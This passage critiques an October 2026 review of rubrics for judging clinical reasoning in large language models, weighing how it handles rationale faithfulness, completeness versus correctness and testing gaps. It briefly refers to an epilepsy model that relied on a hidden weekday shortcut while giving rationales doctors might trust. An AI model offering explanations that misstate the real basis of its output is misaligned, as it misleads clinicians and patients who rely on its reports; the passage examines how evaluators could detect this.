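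The October 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* comes closest to the right way to measure faithfulness. It argues that a scoring rubric can check a rationale's content but not why the model produced it, so faithfulness needs a separate study that intervenes on the model's input or reasoning. It also separates completeness from correctness. In one benchmark it describes, models covered more than two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists on average, but the best model's overall score was only 33.4 out of 100.

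Testers who followed this advice could expose the epilepsy model's shortcut by changing the weekday, if they thought to try it. They still wouldn't learn whether doctors had believed the rationale, because the review leaves out research on how decision-support tools change clinicians' behaviour. The scoring instrument it proposes doesn't exist yet, and its template for testing faithfulness, Afolabi and colleagues' redaction experiment, has trouble with duplicated evidence. Like the other two guides, the review doesn't call for comparing a specialized model with its general base, so none of the three would show whether specialization had caused the problem.
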